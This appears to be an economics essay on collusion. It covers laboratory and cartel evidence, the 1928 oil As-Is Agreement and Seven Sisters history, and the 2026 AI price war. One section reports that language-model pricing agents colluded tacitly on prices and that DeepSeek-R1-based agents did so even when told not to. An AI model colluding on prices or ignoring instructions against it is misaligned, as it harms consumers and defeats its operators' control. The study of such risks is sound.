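In *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) measured how communication affects collusion. They assigned 180 participants to markets of two, four or six identical firms, which chose their output in each of 24 rounds. In half the markets, participants could exchange anonymous typed messages for a minute before the first round and for 30 seconds before each later one. They could make any promises they liked, but these were not binding.

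| Number of firms | Output per firm predicted under competition | Actual output without chat | Actual output with chat | Output that maximizes joint profit | Increase in profit from chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.0 | 28.9 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 7% |
| 4 | 19.8 | 19.2 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 54% |
| 6 | 14.1 | 14.9 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 133% |

Without chat, pairs reached the most profitable output in 23 percent of rounds, and larger groups never did. With chat, pairs did so in 63 percent of rounds, groups of four in 67 percent and groups of six in 49 percent.

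Every group had enough reason to keep colluding once it had started, so patience cannot explain the difference. Collusion can be sustained in this game if the discount factor is at least 0.53 for two firms, 0.61 for four and 0.67 for six. The game was certain to last 20 rounds, and after that each round had a five-in-six chance of leading to another, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.83. The larger groups instead lacked a way to settle on a common plan. The chat logs support this reading, since the words that most distinguished the groups included "25" for pairs, "12" for groups of four and "8" for groups of six, which are roughly the most profitable outputs.

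Talking does not always offset the difficulty of colluding in larger groups. Fonseca and Normann (2012) ran a similar experiment in which firms set prices, so a single firm that undercut the others could leave them with no sales. Larger groups colluded less even when they could talk, and groups with an intermediate number of firms gained most from talking.

Cartels are often larger than the groups that collude without talking. Davies and Olczak examined 41 cartels that the European Commission successfully prosecuted between 1990 and 2006. The median cartel had five members and the average was six. Four other samples have medians between six and ten. Many cartels also had members of very unequal size. In one common pattern, the largest member had about half of the cartel's sales and the next largest had a fifth or less. Only five of the 41 had the two large, similar leaders that the Commission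 associated with tacit collusion.

Tacit collusion thus seems rare beyond two or three firms, while cartels of five or six are ordinary. Communication probably explains much of this difference, but the cartel records alone are not enough to show this. Two similar firms that can collude tacitly have little reason to risk prosecution, so they may never form a cartel. Larger cartels may also be easier to catch because more people can confess. And some cartels may be large partly because their high prices keep firms in business that would otherwise have failed. The laboratory evidence avoids these problems because the experimenters decided who could talk and observed every group, including those that failed to collude.

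Fonseca and colleagues also conclude that a market that meets every condition on the checklist may have no cartel, because the firms already earn high profits without one. The checklist can therefore be right about where collusion is easy and still be a poor guide to where prosecutors will find cartels. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) reports that US authorities prosecuted more than 500 price-fixing cartels between 1961 and 2013, so many firms evidently thought talking to each other was worth the legal risk.

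### What ends a cartel

An agreement to collude may not last. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of cartels from the nineteenth century to the 1990s. The average duration was about five years overall and ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across studies. Many cartels collapsed within a year, while others survived for decades. Three early oil cartels lasted two years on average, but the De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown.

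Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels broke up most often because outsiders entered the market or because members could not agree on how to adapt to changing conditions. Cheating was a less common cause, although Stigler's theory of secret price cuts suggests it should be the main one. Their finding supports the checklist on entry barriers, and it suggests that a cartel's members have to keep finding a common plan. A maverick can also end a cartel. A 1990 cartel in aluminum phosphide lasted less than a year because a major producer refused to raise its price.

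The cartels that lasted tended to have an organization behind them. Some sold through a joint agency or had members report regularly to one another or to a third party. Executives often set the policy and left the monitoring and bargaining to lower-level managers. Cartels in industries with many firms almost always relied on a trade association. These cartels created much of the transparency that the checklist treats as a feature of the market.

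A later study by the same two economists, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), found that changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long international cartels lasted, while market interest rates did not. A firm in financial trouble may need money now, whatever the interest rate. Cartels were less likely to break up if they had planned how to compensate members when demand shifted, and more likely to if they retaliated against suspected cheating. Retaliation may have hastened the breakup or merely been a sign that the cartel was already failing. Either way, the finding fits poorly with Green and Porter's account of price wars as a routine part of sustaining collusion.

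Researchers know about many of these cartels only because the authorities caught them, so the durations could be unrepresentative. One partial check is that legal US export cartels typically lasted about five years, roughly as long as prosecuted US cartels. But legal cartels could keep records and meet openly, and neither sample measures how long tacit collusion lasts. Duration is also an imperfect measure of success, since some cartels continued formally but had little effect on prices.

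### AI pricing agents

Experiments with AI agents let researchers vary one condition at a time over hundreds of rounds. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026) had language models set prices for competing sellers. Most of the agents ran on a small, 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from DeepSeek. The agents saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and their own sales and profits, but they did not know how demand depended on price and could not communicate. The researchers told some agents to value future profits highly and others to maximize only immediate profit. They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

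| Pairing | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a model less than half the size | $1.78 | 21% |

Two patient agents charged close to the monopoly price of $1.92, while two agents with different time horizons charged much less. Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience disrupt collusion. However, the mixed pair was also less patient on average, and its price was about midway between those of the two pairs with matching time horizons. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of a difference in patience and lower patience overall.

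The transparency result is easier to explain, because the agent that could not see its rival's prices settled on about $1.60 and ignored attempts to lead the price higher. The better-informed agent then undercut it. Patient agents also failed to settle on a stable price against an older type of algorithm that learns by trial and error, because it did not respond to their attempts to cooperate.

Differences in model size hardly affected the final price, although the agents took 458 rounds to converge instead of 195. The larger model became the price leader and the smaller one learned to follow. This is consistent with the checklist's claim about symmetry, because the larger model had no advantage in cost or product quality, so its owner had no more to gain by defecting than the smaller model's owner. The two models also came from the same family, so they may have reasoned similarly.

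Adding sellers made collusion slower and less stable, but it did not restore full competition. Three patient agents charged $2.00, four charged $1.63, and five never converged, with the lowest price ending at $1.51 on average. Keppo and colleagues compare all of these with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but in their demand model the competitive price falls to about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Prices were therefore 46, 23 and 15 percent above the competitive level. The three agents reached the price that a single owner of all three businesses would choose, whereas the human groups of three that Huck and colleagues tested came close to competing. This comparison is rough because the games differed. The agents also all ran on the same model, which may have helped them settle on the same price without talking.

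Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that agents based on DeepSeek-R1 tended to collude tacitly even when told not to. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two patient agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini charged 57 percent more than the competitive price before they were told to avoid collusion. Afterward, they charged about $1.04, barely above their cost of $1.00 and well below what sellers competing for profit would charge. Both experiments used small or older models in simplified markets with no new entrants, so they cannot establish how often newer agents collude in practice. Even where such an instruction works, a seller that profits from high prices has little reason to give it.

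## What does the oil companies' 1928 agreement show?

Unlike sellers in laboratory experiments, the large oil companies had a shared history and the backing of governments. Investigators and historians later obtained enough of their letters and minutes to trace how they restrained competition for several decades. In 1928 the heads of three companies agreed to stop taking one another's customers. This was explicit collusion, with quotas and committees. Over the next thirty years the companies came to rely less on such agreements and more on owning oilfields together, which left each of them less able to undercut the others.

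### A price war and a truce

The Soviet government seized Russia's oilfields after the revolution of 1917. Royal Dutch Shell, which had bought claims to some of the seized properties, wanted Western companies to boycott Soviet oil. Standard Oil of New York (later Mobil) had too little crude of its own, so it bought Soviet oil and sold it in India. Shell responded by cutting prices there, and the price war spread around the world as the companies attacked each other's markets.

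Shell, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company (later BP) and Standard Oil of New Jersey (later Exxon), the three largest international oil companies, soon wanted a truce. BP's chairman, John Cadman, first arranged with Shell to pool their business in India, with the permission of the British government, which owned most of BP. In February 1928 he wrote to Walter Teagle, the president of Exxon, to propose a "clearing-house" for questions of the highest policy. That August, Henri Deterding of Shell invited both men to Achnacarry, a castle he was renting in the Scottish Highlands. Business Recorder reports that Teagle would afterwards say only that they had gone for the grouse shooting.

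The companies settled the text by September 17 but never signed it. These were the main terms of the As-Is Agreement, as it came to be known:

- Each company kept the share of each market that it had in 1928, and could sell more only as the market grew.
- Companies opened their existing facilities to one another and swapped products so that each market got its oil from the nearest source.
- They would build new facilities only when demand required it.
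- They would stop surplus oil in one region from upsetting prices in another.
- They would base prices everywhere on the price at the US Gulf coast.

The companies avoided a long argument over what share each deserved by starting from their 1928 shares. The limit on building made defection less attractive, because a company that cuts its price gains little without spare capacity to serve the customers it wins.

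### Gulf-plus pricing

Under the pricing rule, called Gulf-plus, a buyer paid the price at the Gulf of Mexico plus the cost of shipping from there, wherever the oil came from.

Suppose oil sells for $1.00 a barrel at the Gulf of Mexico and costs 50 cents to ship to Italy. An Italian buyer then pays $1.50 for any company's oil. If BP can ship a barrel from Iran for 35 cents, it keeps the other 15 cents as "phantom freight", a charge for shipping that never happened. If the barrel also costs BP 30 cents to produce, its total cost is 65 cents and it makes 85 cents. If shipping from the Gulf of Mexico to the Persian Gulf costs 80 cents, buyers near the Iranian fields pay $1.80 for oil that has traveled a few miles.

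Companies with cheap oil could therefore keep the savings as profit, but not use them to undercut American oil. The rule also made open price cuts easy to spot, because anyone who knew the Gulf price and the freight rates could work out what a rival should be charging in any port. The companies planned a joint office to draw up tables of freight rates six months ahead.

### The oil outside the agreement

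US antitrust law kept the agreement out of the American market, but American exports made up a third of the oil consumed in the rest of the world. Seventeen companies joined an association to manage those exports, which US law allowed, but its members never controlled more than 45 percent of the exports. Every member also had a veto. In 1930 one member, possibly Shell, apparently blocked an agreement on export prices, and the association collapsed.

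Prospectors struck oil in East Texas the same year. Under American law, oil belonged to whoever pumped it out, even if it had flowed from under a neighbor's land, so every landowner had reason to pump as fast as possible. The companies could not have policed so many producers. The historian Edward Peter Fitzgerald describes how federal and state regulators, including the Texas Railroad Commission, instead protected domestic producers against cheap oil.

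Soviet and Romanian exports were growing too. In Britain, brokers bought single cargoes and resold them to independent retailers, which the large companies called "pirates" and which sold unbranded petrol at cut prices. The companies reached an understanding with the Soviet oil trade in early 1929. But *City Is Mystified by Oil Agreement*, a newspaper cable from that March, reported that Shell and Moscow described its terms differently.

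The companies kept revising their rules. From 1930 they applied the agreement mainly through local cartels. A company that sold more than its quota had to pass customers to the others during the year or, failing that, pay them the proceeds. This was gentler than a price war and probably sensible, since Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels last longer when they plan for compensation. In 1932 the companies began offering outsiders quotas larger than their 1928 shares, and set up committees in London and New York, with a secretariat to collect sales figures. In 1934 they even restricted advertising budgets and the number of signs at petrol stations. They resisted a proposal to let outside auditors check their sales, but a 1937 version of the agreement required audits and a monthly exchange of figures.

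### Did prices and shares hold?

By Fitzgerald's figures, the system eventually regulated 85 percent of crude output and 90 percent of product sales outside the United States. But a company could take part without earning much from it. J. H. Bamberg, who wrote a history of BP, found no sign that the company made the high returns of a successful cartel member, and concluded that the agreement did not protect it from falling prices during the Depression.

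Market shares also drifted, and by 1935 so many companies were selling above or below their quotas that the group replaced the 1928 figures. In the Far East, a joint venture of Standard Oil of California (Socal, later Chevron) and Texaco regularly exceeded its quota, though Texaco's chairman assured Cadman in 1937 that it wanted to collaborate. By the end of 1936 the companies had canceled the last worldwide version of the agreement and left their local subsidiaries to settle most disputes.

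The agreement was therefore a weak cartel at best, but it may still have had some effect. The Depression would have pushed prices down anyway, and nobody can observe how far they would have fallen under free competition. The agreement's worldwide versions lasted about eight years, longer than the average cartel, and Gulf-plus pricing survived through the Second World War with some changes.

The best-known account of the system is *The International Petroleum Cartel*, a report by the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that a Senate committee published in 1952. The staff found that seven companies controlled most of the oil, refineries and transport outside the United States through layers of jointly owned subsidiaries. They argued that this concentration made it easier for companies to make and keep agreements on price and production. According to the FTC's own history of the episode,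 the staff described their work as merely descriptive. *Oil Accused*, a comment in the British magazine The Spectator that year, found neither "a very sinister plot" nor a new story in the report.

Historians still disagree about whether the companies acted as a cartel, and against whom. *Squabbling Sisters* contrasts the view that they mainly joined forces against the oil-producing countries with the view of Edith Penrose and Francisco Parra, who concluded that offtake agreements held production down. These agreements govern how much oil each partner may take from a shared field. If Penrose and Parra are right, the contracts between co-owners were the most effective restraint, and the sales quotas of the 1930s mattered less.

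### Owning the oil together

The seven companies in the FTC report became known as the Seven Sisters: Exxon, Shell, BP, Mobil, Texaco, Socal and Gulf. Several had been partners since 1928, when BP, Shell, a French company and an American group each took 23.75 percent of what became the Iraq Petroleum Company. The businessman Calouste Gulbenkian held the remaining 5 percent. In the Red Line Agreement, the partners promised not to seek oil separately in the former Ottoman Empire, which gave each a veto over the others' expansion there.

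Such a partnership can restrict output without a cartel office. The partners have to plan production together, so each learns how much oil the others expect to need, and none can secretly develop a new field to win customers. A Global Policy Forum excerpt from John Blair's work on oil describes how the Iraq Petroleum Company held back production and worked to hide this from the Iraqi government. The company had held the area east of the Tigris since 1931 but had developed only one field there by 1950.

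Socal and Texaco had not signed the Red Line Agreement, and together they controlled the Saudi concession through their company Aramco. By 1947 they had tripled their market share. They could produce Saudi oil for 33 cents a barrel and sell it for as little as 90 cents, while the older companies charged $1.30 or more. They were mavericks with the cheapest oil in the world. *Multinational Oil Corporations and U.S. Foreign Policy* (US Senate Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations, 1975) uses company papers to show how the established firms brought them in.

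Exxon and Mobil offered to buy into Aramco and sell its oil through their own outlets. Ronald Stoner, a Socal director, argued against the deal in June 1946. He wrote that Exxon was tied to Shell in its overseas fields, so it could not expand production without strengthening Shell too. He argued that Socal and Texaco had no such partner and could take markets from both Exxon and Shell. He suggested raising money by selling oil to smaller American companies instead.

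Socal calculated that it would gain from the merger. If Exxon joined, Aramco could sell 18.8 billion barrels over the life of the concession instead of 9.2 billion, and its value would double from $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion. Socal's share would fall from a half to a third, but the value of that share would rise from $550 million to about $730 million. In 1947, Exxon bought 30 percent of Aramco and Mobil bought 10 percent.

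Exxon had also planned for the risk that its new partners would go on undercutting it. If each owner could take oil from Aramco at cost, Socal and Texaco could use it to win Exxon's customers. Exxon wanted Aramco to charge its owners a higher price and share the profit among them. An owner that took more oil to sell cheaply would then give part of its margin to the other owners. A Mobil executive wrote that this would help stabilize the world price. Exxon and Mobil did not mention this pricing plan until the merger was done, and Socal had wrongly assumed it could go on selling at 90 cents.

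The companies had good reason to want such control. An American government mission estimated in 1944 that for at least 10 to 15 years the Middle East could produce up to four times the oil it was likely to sell. With that much spare capacity, open competition would have driven prices far down.

### Restraint without an agreement

In 1951 Iran nationalized BP's oilfields, and the other large companies refused to buy the oil. Howard Page of Exxon later told the Senate subcommittee that this was not a boycott, because Exxon had not been buying Iranian oil before and BP was threatening to sue anyone who did. The subcommittee accepted both points but added that a company with its own concessions was unlikely to help a government profit from seizing a rival's, because its own might be next. This parallel conduct benefited BP, but fear of lawsuits and of further nationalizations can explain it without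 any agreement among the companies or threat of retaliation by rivals.

After a coup that the US Central Intelligence Agency assisted, the companies returned to Iran in 1954 as a consortium. BP held 40 percent, Shell 14 percent, the French company 6 percent and the five large American companies the other 40 percent. Smaller American companies protested and asked for 36 percent but got 5, which Page agreed was "window dressing". Unlike the smaller companies, the larger ones could make room for Iran's oil by holding back production elsewhere in the Middle East, where they also owned oil. They obtained the Saudi king's consent to do so.

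The US government had asked the oil companies to take part in the consortium while it was suing them. The State Department regarded the companies as instruments of foreign policy, and the Justice Department regarded them as a cartel. President Truman ended a criminal investigation in January 1953 on national security grounds and ordered a civil case instead. BP and Shell soon dropped out of the case because they were beyond the court's jurisdiction. It ended in 1968 without a trial, in settlements that one of its original prosecutors called "cosmetic". Congress had already created a procedure for exempting arrangements like the consortium from antitrust law, but it required regular reports on the harm to competition, and the Eisenhower administration did not use it.

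### What broke the companies' hold

Outsiders with their own oil gradually weakened the system. Libya gave concessions to independent companies because they had few other interests in the Eastern Hemisphere. Exxon might pump less in Libya to protect the price of its Saudi oil, but an independent with no Saudi oil had no such reason to limit production. By 1970 the independents were producing half of Libya's oil, as Anthony Sampson recounts in his history of the Seven Sisters.

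State buyers and sellers added to the pressure. Sampson's chapter *OPEC*, in the same book, describes how Enrico Mattei, the head of Italy's state oil company, bought Soviet crude for 60 cents a barrel less than Middle Eastern oil. India's government used a similar Soviet offer to force three of the large companies to cut their prices.

The companies paid taxes to the producing countries based on an official "posted" price, so when they gave customers discounts, their profits fell but their taxes did not. In August 1960 Exxon responded by cutting its posted price by an average of 10 cents, against the advice of some of its directors. BP publicly regretted the cut, but it and the others followed until their prices were level again. The companies had matched a price change led by one of them, this time a cut made at the expense of the producing countries.

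A month later, five countries that supplied 80 percent of the world's oil exports founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). One Kuwaiti told Sampson that they had learned how to do it from the companies' cartel. OPEC prevented further cuts in posted prices but struggled to limit production. In 1965 its members allowed Saudi Arabia, which had missed the meeting, to raise output by 9 percent, but the Saudis raised it by 18 percent. The large companies kept playing the governments off against one another for some years, but by 1973 Libya and Algeria had largely ended their dependence on these companies.

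### What carries over to AI

The frontier AI industry also has few leading companies, and they too have spent enormous sums on facilities that cost more to build than to run. If data center capacity exceeds demand, AI companies will face the same temptation to cut prices as oil companies with idle wells, and the same reason to restrain one another's building. Some already have financial ties. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic, a direct competitor.

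Governments may be as lenient with AI developers as they were with oil companies. The US government tolerated the oil companies' arrangements because it thought they served national security, and it now treats leadership in AI as a matter of national power. American and Chinese developers would find it harder to reach an agreement than American and British oil companies did, because the oil companies' governments were allies and shared an interest in keeping the Soviet Union out of Iran.

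The As-Is Agreement itself would be hard to copy. Kerosene from Iran and Texas was similar enough that the companies could set quotas by volume and use a single price formula. AI developers would have to decide whether to count users, revenue or computing power, and how to price models that differ in quality. Oil technology also changed slowly enough for companies to use 1928 market shares for seven years. In AI, new models can change the ranking within months, and a company that expected to move ahead would have little reason to accept last year's share.

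Joint ownership can work even when products differ, so it could restrain AI developers where quotas would fail. If two developers owned a large data center together and had to agree on expanding it, each would know roughly how much computing power the other planned to use there and could veto an increase. They could still compete through better research or computing power from elsewhere, as Socal and Texaco competed using Saudi oil until Exxon bought a share of it.

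## Are frontier AI developers competing on price and quality today?

Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on one large marketplace for AI models at some point in 2025, whereas the oil companies of 1928 tried to freeze their market shares. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices repeatedly, once on the same day. Rivals colluding on price would not normally do this. It is harder to tell whether developers are holding back in research, or how long investors will keep funding the price war.

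### How many sellers there are

The OECD counts a developer as a leader if no rival offers a better model at the same price, so its eight leaders include some that sell cheap models of middling ability. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the total number of developers selling language models for reasoning, coding and similar work rose from 9 to 47, and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453.

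A developer usually keeps its place among the leaders for only a few months. Frequent overtaking makes collusion harder if firms that fall behind drop out. But if the same few firms take turns in the lead, each can expect the others to be around to retaliate.

The leading AI models have been close substitutes for some time. In 2023, no other model matched OpenAI's GPT-4. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reported that by November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed it, and users comparing answers preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only 58 percent of the time. When a rival took first place in that ranking, OpenAI tended to release an update soon afterwards. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

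### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two could. Korinek and Vipra think AI may be becoming one. Spending on computing power to train frontier models had grown about threefold a year for 15 years, while running a finished model cost little. As training gets more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra compare AI to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, which competed at a loss for years until one or a few survivors could charge monopoly prices. A developer with better AI might also use it to build the next model faster, extending its lead. But the AI market is growing too, and they say nobody knows whether it will grow faster than the cost of training.

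In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that training is cheap relative to the revenue it makes possible. They estimate that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train and that running OpenAI's models costs about $5 billion, compared with expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. They also argue that followers can catch up cheaply. Doubling a model's performance takes vastly more computing power, so a rival with much less can get close, and the cost of reaching any given level of performance halves about every eight months. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, but in late 2024 DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib argue that the railroads would not have been much of a monopoly either if the cost of laying rail had fallen that fast.

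They also doubt that the most popular developer will pull ahead by collecting the most user data. User data matters less now because developers improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems that engineers built.

Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the DeepSeek figure excludes research done before the final training run. Their argument is also stronger for last year's capabilities than for the newest ones, which a leading developer may have to itself for several months.

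Tacit collusion requires only a few sellers who expect to stay in the market, not a monopoly or high barriers to entry everywhere. High training costs and low running costs would give those sellers a strong motive to collude. Goldstein and Salib illustrate this with two factories, either of which could make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If the factories compete on price, each ends up charging only what an extra ball costs to make, and neither recovers what it cost to build. Tacit collusion could prevent this, although Goldstein and Salib write that only an illegal agreement could.

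### What customers did in 2025

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on the market. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection, and company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud for July 2023 to June 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young technology firms, so its market shares do not represent the whole industry.

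Developers bill business customers by the token, a fragment of text. The lowest price for GPT-4-level performance fell about a thousandfold in two years. Developers' shares of usage also changed quickly. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's traffic peaked at half in early 2025, Google had just over 40 percent by the middle of the year, and xAI took a large share from both after August. None of the ten most used models in December existed in February.

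The market for any one kind of work was more concentrated than the market as a whole. The markets for programming, health and marketing were each about as concentrated as a market split equally between two or three firms. So some buyers were choosing among very few sellers, though the marketplace listed 85 developers.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how strongly customers respond to price by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. The estimated elasticity was 1.11, so a host that charged 10 percent less sold about 12 percent more. Its revenue barely rose, so it had little to gain from undercutting. But a seller that permanently faced this elasticity would maximize profit by charging about ten times its running cost, which is implausible when some models have more than 20 hosts. Customers probably respond more strongly over months than over days. The estimate also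 has a wide margin of error and covers only open-weight models, so it does not measure how readily customers switch between OpenAI and Anthropic.

In mid-2025, slightly more than half of firms on Azure used a single model in a given month, down from over 75 percent two years earlier, and most of the others gave one model more than 90 percent of their business. These firms weren't necessarily loyal, since a firm can use one model at a time and replace it often. But when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, most of the new model's customers on OpenRouter came from the previous Claude model, and rivals lost few. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a huge share within a week without slowing the leaders' growth. A developer that watches only its own sales could easily miss a rival's price cut that attracts new business rather than the developer's existing customers.

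In 2026 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published a version by three of the researchers, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, also called *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. It uses only the OpenRouter data, and its abstract repeats the findings on prices and turnover but not on elasticity or reliance on one model. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by the blogger asator, quotes passages that attribute falling prices to smaller models that can now do the same work, hardware and software that run models more efficiently, and competition among sellers. By comparison, the price of a long-distance phone call fell 90 percent in the 15 years after deregulation.

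### The price cuts of 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI was considering steep price cuts because it expected Anthropic to cut its prices, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by The News International in *OpenAI may cut prices before Anthropic does, report says* (2026). Woolf (2026) compiled the dates and prices in the table in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. Input is the text a customer sends, output is the text the model writes, and cached input is text the model processed in an earlier step.

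| Date | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.50 |
| June 26 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.10 |
| June 30 | Anthropic Sonnet 5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 |
| July 24 | Anthropic Opus 5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.50 |
| July 30 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 |
| August 21 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.40 |
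| September 1 | Anthropic Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.25 |
| September 3 | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 |
| September 22 | OpenAI GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 |
| September 22 | Anthropic Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 |
| September 29 | OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 |

OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80 percent on July 30, only three weeks after the model's launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The same day, it cut the price of its mid-range model, Terra, by 20 percent and left the price of its strongest, Sol, unchanged. OpenAI presented the cuts as savings passed on to customers in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). An announcement on its developer forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, reported 20 percent lower serving costs and over 15 percent better efficiency in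 generating tokens.

Even if those two gains multiply, they reduce costs by only about 30 percent. If the new price of 20 cents covers Luna's costs, the old cost was at most 29 cents, and OpenAI was charging at least three and a half times its cost at launch. Otherwise, it now sells Luna at a loss or made savings it did not mention. Competition probably explains much of the cut. Woolf points out that Luna would have lost to a DeepSeek model at the old price, by OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost. Stenlund (2026), in *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*, also links the cuts to DeepSeek and Moonshot, which were winning business customers in the United States and Europe.

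Eleven days after the Luna cut, Anthropic made Sonnet 5's low introductory price permanent instead of raising it as planned. On September 22, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, which manages corporate spending, told Nolan (*What AI slowdown?*, 2026) that the two companies were in a price war that was eroding their ability to profit.

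Market-wide price measures also fell. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by late October an index from the data company Silicon Data was below $1 per million tokens, down 54 percent from its May peak. Ramp's index of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic was down 48 percent from February.

### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

A customer's total bill can rise even when the price per token falls. Suppose a chatbot answers a question with 10,000 tokens at $2 per million, which costs 2 cents. If an AI agent then does the whole job with a million tokens at $1 per million, the price per token has halved but the job costs $1. The OECD warns that agents can raise the cost of using AI in this way.

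The cost of a given task can fall faster than the price per token if newer models need fewer tokens or make fewer mistakes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*, OpenAI said that a task costing a dollar on the leading models of a year earlier cost about 6 cents on Luna.

Customers kept upgrading to better models during 2025, so the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed roughly flat even as the price of any given level of performance fell sharply. The OECD's quality-adjusted index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, far less than the thousandfold drop that Demirer and colleagues found. The results differ because the OECD tracks prices across the market, whereas Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest model at a fixed level of performance.

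The October indexes, by contrast, can overstate price cuts because they also fall when customers move to cheaper models or when agents reuse more cached text. An index could drop by half without any developer changing its rates, so the dated price lists are better evidence of competition.

### What rivals can see

Developers post their prices publicly, and OpenRouter collects them automatically and publishes how heavily customers use each model. A developer can therefore detect a rival's list price cut within hours and measure the effect on usage within days. Contracts usually require cloud companies that resell closed models to charge the same price as the developer, which leaves a developer fewer ways to undercut a collusive price secretly. Developers can also compare the quality of rival models soon after release using standard tests called benchmarks.

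Price lists omit much of what customers pay for. In September Anthropic raised its usage limits and cut prices. xAI promoted Grok Code Fast 1 by offering it free to users of one coding app. Large customers may also negotiate private terms, which is where Stigler expected colluding firms to cheat. In 2026, though, the developers cut their publicly posted rates.

### What would count as evidence of collusion?

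Two models with the same list prices can still differ in cost. Fable 5.1 and Astra had the same rates for new input and output, but Anthropic charged a quarter of Astra's rate for cached input on Fable 5.1. Woolf estimates that cached input makes up 96 to 99 percent of the tokens that coding agents use. A job with 970,000 tokens of cached input, 20,000 of new input and 10,000 of output would cost $1.67 on Astra and $0.94 on Fable 5.1, or 44 percent less, assuming both models need the same number of tokens.

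Parallel pricing means that rivals change their prices in the same way at about the same time. American courts require "plus factors" before they infer an agreement from it. These are circumstances that make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. Typical examples are a motive to collude, private contacts followed by a price change, and conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same, such as raising prices when demand is weak. The standard is hard to meet. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in favor of four phone companies that had raised the price of text messages at about the same time, because the evidence was as consistent with tacit collusion as with an agreement.

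High fixed costs give AI developers a motive to collude, and safety discussions give them occasions to talk. But nothing in the 2026 price record looks like a sacrifice that made sense only if rivals joined in. The planned price increase for Sonnet 5 came closest to an opportunity for collusion. Anthropic had announced it in advance, and OpenAI could have held its own prices and waited. Instead, OpenAI cut its prices, and Anthropic dropped the increase. Introductory discounts are ordinary marketing, so the announcement was not necessarily an invitation to collude, but colluding firms would probably have let the increase go ahead.

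Economists also use statistical screens, which search price data for patterns that are common under collusion and rare under competition. One such screen looks for prices that hardly move. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues found in *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (2006) that when a group of companies stopped rigging bids for frozen fish sold to the US military, the average price fell by 16 percent and the standard deviation of prices more than tripled.

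This screen would have flagged the closed AI models of 2025. Weighted by usage, their prices changed in only 0.9 percent of weeks, compared with 10.5 percent for open-weight models, and new versions often launched at the old version's price. An innocent explanation is that developers may have preferred to compete on quality, since a better model at the same price is a better deal. Many hosts sell the same open-weight model, so they can compete on little besides price and speed.

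The price cuts of 2026 ended that stability. The collapse of a cartel could explain this, but so could the arrival of cheap Chinese models in a competitive market. If the cuts were a price war of the kind Green and Porter described, prices should later recover without any rise in costs. Prices had not recovered by the end of October.

Falling prices alone are weak evidence of competition, because even a monopolist usually lowers its price when its costs fall. Unstable market shares are better evidence, since colluding firms generally try to preserve their shares. Kharazian told Phillips that a new model can shift billions of dollars of business spending from one provider to another within a month. In October, Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) reported that OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic.

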